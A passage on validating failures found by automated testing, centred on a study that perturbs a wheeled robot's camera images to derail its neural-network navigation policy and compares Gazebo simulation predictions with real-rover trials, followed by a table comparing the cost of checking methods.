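Robot trials test a found failure without any equations. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) worked with a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. Its navigation policy is a neural network that turns each camera image into a speed and a rate of turn. They attacked this policy and used Gazebo, a conventional robot simulator rather than a learned one, to predict what the real rover would do.

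The search places up to ten small circular patches of noise on the camera image, covering less than 10 percent of it. It looks for patches that alter few pixels but change the steering as much as possible on average over 51 representative images. The search uses neither Gazebo nor the rover. Sohail and colleagues ran the 600 resulting perturbations in Gazebo and chose 60 for the real rover. Thirty had driven the simulated rover off its track, some early and some late, and thirty had not. Each of the 60 had two simulated runs and one real run, giving 120 comparisons.

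| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When Gazebo predicted a failure, the real rover failed in 58 of 61 comparisons, a precision of 95 percent. The real rover left the track in 43 of its 60 runs, so always predicting failure would have been right 72 percent of the time. Because the 61 comparisons come from only about 30 different perturbations, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 80 percent.

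Gazebo was much worse at predicting safe cases. In 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one left it. The recall, the share of real failures that Gazebo predicted, was 0.67. This figure depends on the choice to test 30 perturbations that failed in simulation and 30 that did not. In a typical search, about 70 percent of the perturbations failed in simulation, which would give a recall of about 0.82.

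The tracks also differed in shape. The simulated one was a large oval with long straights, and the real one was a U with tighter turns, where the rover has less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues use this to explain why the real rover usually failed sooner. A harder track would also turn some simulated successes into real failures, which may partly explain the low recall, and make predicted failures more likely to occur, which may partly explain the high precision.

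Neither number covers failures that the search never proposed, such as those caused by a wet floor or low sunlight. If 1,000 disturbances could drive the rover off its track, and the search proposes 60, of which 57 really do, the precision is 0.95, but the search has found less than 6 percent of the failures. The recall of 0.67 has the same limit, because it counts only failures among the 60 chosen perturbations.

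The trials also do not establish whether the perturbations can occur. The patches are changes to the camera image, not objects on the track, so the trials show what the rover does when its network receives such an image, but not whether a dirty lens or a faulty sensor would ever produce one.

### The cost of checking each find

| Check | Amount of checking | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
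| Solver run from a found state | 242 turbulence states, four steps each | The correct next states, but not that the state can arise |
| Solver replay of a whole history | Fewer than three 84-minute satellite simulations per violation | That the failure occurs in the solver's version of the system |
| Proof by model checking | Three refinements for the Fujitsu processor | That a requirement holds on every run |
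| Trial on hardware | 60 of 600 perturbations, one run each | That the failure occurs on this robot, on this track |

Hardware trials take the most human effort. Someone had to set up and reset the rover for each run and recharge it when the battery fell below 12 volts. After each recharge, the rover had to complete two normal laps before testing resumed. The search took about 1.6 hours per run on a laptop. Solver checks can also become too slow, and Menghi and colleagues estimated that repeating their full comparison of methods on the satellite model would take about 50 years.

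With so few checks available, it matters how many of the found failures are false alarms. If one in a hundred is real, 60 trials have less than an even chance of confirming even one, whereas if half are real, 60 trials will confirm about 30. A wide search can also repeatedly return the same kind of false alarm, such as a pendulum with the wrong rod length, and never reach the real failures. Model checking avoids this by using each spurious run to improve the model. An engineer can similarly work out which physical law a false alarm breaks and add that law to the search as a constraint.

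When no physical law rules out a failure found in simulation, a prior can still help decide which failures to check first, as long as some checks go to those it rates as unlikely. A few such checks give only weak reassurance, since even if ten of them confirm no failure, as many as a quarter of the remaining failures rated unlikely could still be real. But Sohail and colleagues discovered the 28 failures that Gazebo had missed only because they spent half of their robot trials on perturbations that had looked harmless in simulation.
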